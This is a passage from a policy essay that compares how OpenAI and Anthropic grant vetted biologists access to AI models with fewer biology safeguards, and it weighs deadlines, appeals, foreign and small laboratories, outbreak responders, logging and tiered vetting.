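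If the government put a model under export control again, foreign staff at laboratories would need permission from both the government and the company to use it. The first relief from the June 2026 order went to a list of named organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* quotes Anthropic's description of them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which few biology laboratories do.

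An ordinary export licence would meet several of the criteria for clarity. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the government normally has to decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, though some delays don't count towards that limit. It also gives reasons before it refuses and hears appeals. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after only 84 days, so a licence, like a comfort letter, would have to cover later versions.

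A standing licence under export control could permit any AI company to serve foreign staff at approved laboratories, as long as the model stays on the company's servers and the company keeps records. It could exclude people and institutions on existing US lists of concern. The company would then need to check a laboratory's approval and a few lists instead of asking the Commerce Department about each foreign staff member. Like the UN's aid exemption, though, such a licence would permit companies to serve these scientists without requiring them to.

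### OpenAI's programmes

Biologists can currently get only private licences, which AI companies issue. The company sets the conditions, judges applicants and can revoke permission, and applicants' rights are mostly those in the contract.

OpenAI offers several access routes, including *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which is for organisations that want to use the company's main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine and diagnostic development, public health, biosecurity and supervised teaching. Customers may use the access only for the activities in their approved application, and must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information they supplied.

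To address wrongdoing inside the laboratory, OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Applicants must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate programme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. In the same document, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

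For more advanced work, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, in April 2026. In May it added the Rosalind Biodefense programme, which gives free access to groups building defensive tools, such as early-warning systems and models of how epidemics spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that the programme is open to qualified applicants from any country, and describes a separate route for selected US government bodies and allied partners.

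OpenAI named four early partners across the two routes:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in a system that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help its scientists choose and test medical countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen mutant enzymes, partly for countermeasures.
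- CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, received access for work that included the Ebola outbreak then under way.

Public filters tend to block this kind of defensive work. The Fourth Eon project analyses suspicious DNA orders, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the programme would also let a partner look for ways to evade the checks, which is a harder request to approve.

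OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that approved uses, even for trusted users, exclude help with dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined by the May 2025 US executive order or any later US framework. A laboratory in Nigeria with no American funding would therefore have to follow an American research rule to keep its access. Researchers may also find it hard to tell what is excluded. After NIH's pauses under that order, a tuberculosis researcher could reasonably wonder whether asking GPT-Rosalind about antibiotic resistance would break the terms.

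### Anthropic's programme

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June, The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. Anthropic later built this access programme around the Mythos models and named it the Life Sciences Verification Program.

The programme opened slowly. Anthropic announced on 27 August that it had enrolled the first participants. In early September the programme was still open only to selected US organisations, by invitation, according to R&D World. In a sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic promised further information to organisations that "may be eligible". Life scientists could apply by late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That was more than five months after the launch, whereas Anthropic had taken only about two months to revise the filter for everyone else.

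Participants get a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, and all its other safeguards stay on. In return, they normally let Anthropic store their traffic for 30 days. Neither the September announcement nor the November product page gives the number of participants.

Trusted access could be valuable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, including a protein from the dangerous Nipah virus, and sent the designs to outside laboratories for testing. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would get about ten that worked instead of two or three.

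The US government's role in the programme is unclear. Anthropic calls the government a partner and said in September that the two were coordinating to admit more organisations. If officials can reject an applicant, the programme is partly a government licence, but without the deadline and appeal that export law would normally provide. If officials only advise, Anthropic alone is responsible for rejections.

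Biologists can easily confuse this programme with Anthropic's other offers to scientists. In August the company opened 10,000 free or discounted seats for research groups. It also gives free credits to individual projects, and Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. These offers make Claude cheaper but don't lift the restrictions on biology. The company said in August that biology and chemistry researchers with the new seats would still have to use its Opus models.

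### How the programmes score

OpenAI publishes much more about what it expects from applicants than Anthropic does, but neither company's published terms give the holder much to rely on:

| | OpenAI, trusted access for biology | OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Mostly: required evidence and approved uses | Partly: a description of strong proposals | Few in its announcements |
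| Deadline | None in the terms | None; rolling review | None in its announcements |
| Reasons for refusal | Not promised | No detailed feedback | Not promised |
| Appeal | None in the terms | None, but applicants may resubmit | None in its announcements |
| Reliance | OpenAI may end access at its sole discretion | OpenAI may narrow or revoke access | Not promised |

Reasons for a rejection matter most where the criteria are vague. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says the company gets too many applications to give detailed feedback and contacts applicants who qualify. A rejected laboratory may revise its proposal and reapply, but it has to guess what was wrong. Even a reason chosen from a short standard list would help, and choosing one would take a reviewer seconds.

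Laboratories also need access they can rely on, which is harder to provide. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund and can change its terms by posting new ones, though the changes don't apply to past use. A laboratory that builds a three-year vaccine project around OpenAI's model could lose access, and the project with it, in an afternoon. But a company needs to act that fast when someone has stolen a researcher's password. It could keep suspending accounts immediately but promise an explanation within a few days and a review by someone outside the company. A wrongly suspected laboratory would then lose perhaps a week instead of the project.

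Anthropic has gone further in cybersecurity. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, so that a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. That programme had the advantage of six months' experience with trusted users. Another reason to move more slowly in biology is that a new vaccine takes much longer than a software patch, which companies can issue within days of an attack.

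### Laboratories outside the United States

In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it wanted to add international partners as quickly as possible. It opened applications for Mythos 5.2 without stating on the product page whether foreign laboratories qualify.

The government may have made the US limit a condition of its partnership, or Anthropic may have feared another order like the one in June. The announcements fit either explanation.

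OpenAI's biodefence programme accepts applications from anywhere. A separate route for governments covers only the United States and its allies, so a health ministry in any other country would have to compete for a place in the general programme.

Anthropic bars legal residents of nine countries, including Sudan, Syria, Myanmar and Iran, from receiving free research credits, whatever their research. The company already gives each application a biosecurity assessment, so it could in principle judge these scientists individually. Some of the exclusions may be legally necessary, but the rules date from August 2026, more than a year after OFAC effectively suspended its sanctions on Syria. Export controls are separate from those sanctions and may still justify excluding residents of Syria. If they don't, the exclusion is de-risking of the kind banks practise.

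### Small groups and students

Large organisations find it easier to meet these conditions. Fortune (2026) named Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia among the firms that had access to Mythos for cybersecurity in June. In biology, a drug company has lawyers to read the terms and a security department to watch for insider threats, but in a laboratory of four people, watching for them may fall to the professor, who also has the most access. Applicants to OpenAI's special access programme also have to go through their account representative, and a small group that pays by credit card may not have one.

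OpenAI also requires customers to cover its costs if someone sues over use that breaks the terms, which moves part of the legal risk from OpenAI to the laboratory. Suppose a university's lawyers put the chance of a $500 million claim at 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, and the university may refuse to sign even though OpenAI is willing to serve it. At the same odds, a small institute with only $2 million to lose has an expected cost of $200 a year, so it may sign without much thought. The clause therefore discourages wealthy and careful institutions most, while the small institute could cover very little of the damage.

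A university consortium or a public health agency could hold a licence on behalf of 50 small laboratories, check their users and keep the records. Large charities already do something similar when they receive foreign money for local groups that can't open their own bank accounts. This would cost less than 50 separate compliance systems, but a mistake by the licence holder could cut off all 50 laboratories at once.

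Students mostly depend on their supervisors for access. Only a principal investigator, who leads a research group, can register for Anthropic's free seats, but they can add everyone in their laboratory. OpenAI's biology terms allow supervised teaching and require applicants to have authority to apply on behalf of their organisation. These limits are sensible because a university can't easily vouch for a student whose project nobody supervises. However, they leave out independent researchers and students whose supervisors don't want the paperwork. Such a student might choose a different subject without ever applying, so the companies would have no record of it.

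### Outbreak responders

A team responding to an outbreak may qualify easily and still get access too late. If cases double every ten days, there will be eight times as many by the end of a 30-day review. The Rosalind Biodefense form has more than a dozen text boxes of up to 2,500 characters each, and OpenAI also asks for a budget and a plan for sharing results. A research group can write that in a week or two, but a hospital with a full isolation ward probably can't.

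The simplest solution is to approve responders before they need the model, as OpenAI did with CEPI. That works for well-known international bodies but not for a provincial hospital that finds the first cases. A company could give such a hospital two weeks of provisional access once a health ministry or recognised agency confirms the outbreak. Company staff could read the records of the hospital's use daily, and the hospital could complete the full application later.

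Attackers might invent an outbreak to get emergency access, so confirmation should come from an agency the company already knows. The company could also limit provisional access to questions about diagnosis, treatment and tracking the disease. In the first two weeks, responders mostly need help with these subjects, and the answers are less useful to an attacker than help with altering the virus.

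### Could trusted access go unused?

Many aid groups knew about the UN's sanctions exemption and saw no benefit from it. Trusted access could fail in a similar way, although a laboratory has fewer parties to satisfy than a charity sending money to Yemen. The laboratory needs its own institution's lawyers to sign, the AI company to approve, and sometimes a government to agree. Once it has access, no intermediary can block its individual questions the way a correspondent bank can block a charity's individual transfers.

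A programme can have a high approval rate even if few of the laboratories that could benefit from it take part. Suppose there are 1,000 such laboratories. Half of them hear about the programme, 200 start the form, 100 finish it and the company approves 80, but only 40 are still using the model three months later. The company can truthfully report an 80% approval rate, even though only 4% of the laboratories that could benefit are using the model.

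To find out where laboratories drop out, a company would have to publish more than the number it approved:

- how many organisations start and finish an application, by country and size
- the typical time to a decision, and how long the slowest tenth wait
- how many it refuses, and for which broad reasons
- how many approved laboratories remain active, and how often the filter still blocks them

An independent survey would also have to ask suitable laboratories why they never applied. Anthropic could start with the research groups on its plan for scientists, which it has already verified. It could calculate what share of the biology groups have applied for Mythos and ask the rest why they haven't.

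Low use of trusted access would not prove that it had failed, however, because some scientists may not need it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its public safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The test covers more than biology, but the small gap suggests that many researchers would gain little from applying. A virologist would gain much more, so the usage figures for virology, toxicology and molecular design matter most.

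The results also show why a company can't safely offer its second-best model without safeguards as a compromise. In Anthropic's protein design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. Unlocking Opus 5.5 for laboratories that failed the checks for Mythos would help both them and an attacker nearly as much as Mythos would.

### When the applicant really is a scientist

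The best reason for strict checks is that some of the people AI companies worry about are scientists. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the people who asked for Claude's help in the two gain-of-function cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report were researchers.

Checking applicants' affiliations would not necessarily have stopped such people. A state laboratory can provide a genuine address, a biosafety committee and a plausible vaccine project. A member of a trusted laboratory can also act alone. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had better credentials than most people who would apply for trusted access.

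Affiliation checks work better against amateurs than against capable states. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey in which more than 100 national security experts saw AI's main threat as helping less-skilled people and states develop such weapons. Someone with no laboratory, supervisor or biosafety approval would struggle to get through OpenAI's form. A capable state would get through much more easily, but it has its own experts and may need the model less.

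The September report is limited evidence, because Anthropic chose the cases and has an interest in showing that its access controls and stored records are necessary. The five cases also can't show how common such use is, since the company can count only what it detects. But they are enough to show that a university email address alone should not give someone access to everything.

A reviewer could check the project as well as the person by asking what the laboratory is trying to make, which virus it will use and whether a biosafety committee has approved the experiments. OpenAI's biology terms partly do this by tying access to an approved purpose. The company or an outside panel could then notice when someone approved to study vaccine targets starts asking how the virus spreads through the air. Projects also change for good reasons, so the laboratory needs a quick way to amend its approval.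 Otherwise its staff will avoid promising questions that seem slightly outside the plan.

Logging helps to catch people who got approval dishonestly or changed their minds afterwards. Anthropic argues that companies need stored data to have even a basic view of misuse. Thirty days of storage may be too short. A six-month project would never have more than about a sixth of its records stored at once, and an attacker could spread suspicious questions across the whole period. But drug companies worry that longer storage could reveal unpatented molecules. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud storage, where software checks them and, by default, the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets, but in a small laboratory the reviewer could be the person under suspicion.

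Tiers of access limit the damage when the checks fail. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask advanced virology questions is an attacker, and that an answer is worth $100 to an honest researcher. A check on institutions turns away 80% of the attackers, which leaves 1 in 5,000. A check on projects then turns away three-quarters of those who remain, leaving 1 in 20,000. The earlier formula for blocking requests gives these results:

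| Average damage if an attacker gets the answer | Answer if the chance of an attacker is below about | Anyone (1 in 1,000) | Institution checked (1 in 5,000) | Institution and project checked (1 in 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In the middle row of this example, the project check determines whether a vaccine laboratory gets answers. The check would make less difference if the same attackers were good at passing both checks, as a well-funded state laboratory might be. In the bottom row, even a thoroughly vetted laboratory should get a refusal unless the answer is worth far more than $100 to it.

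The numbers are invented, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the damage from a particular answer. A question about which Lassa mutations evade antibodies could then belong in the middle or bottom row. Before it approves the laboratory, a company should therefore decide whether the licence covers such questions and write the decision into the terms.
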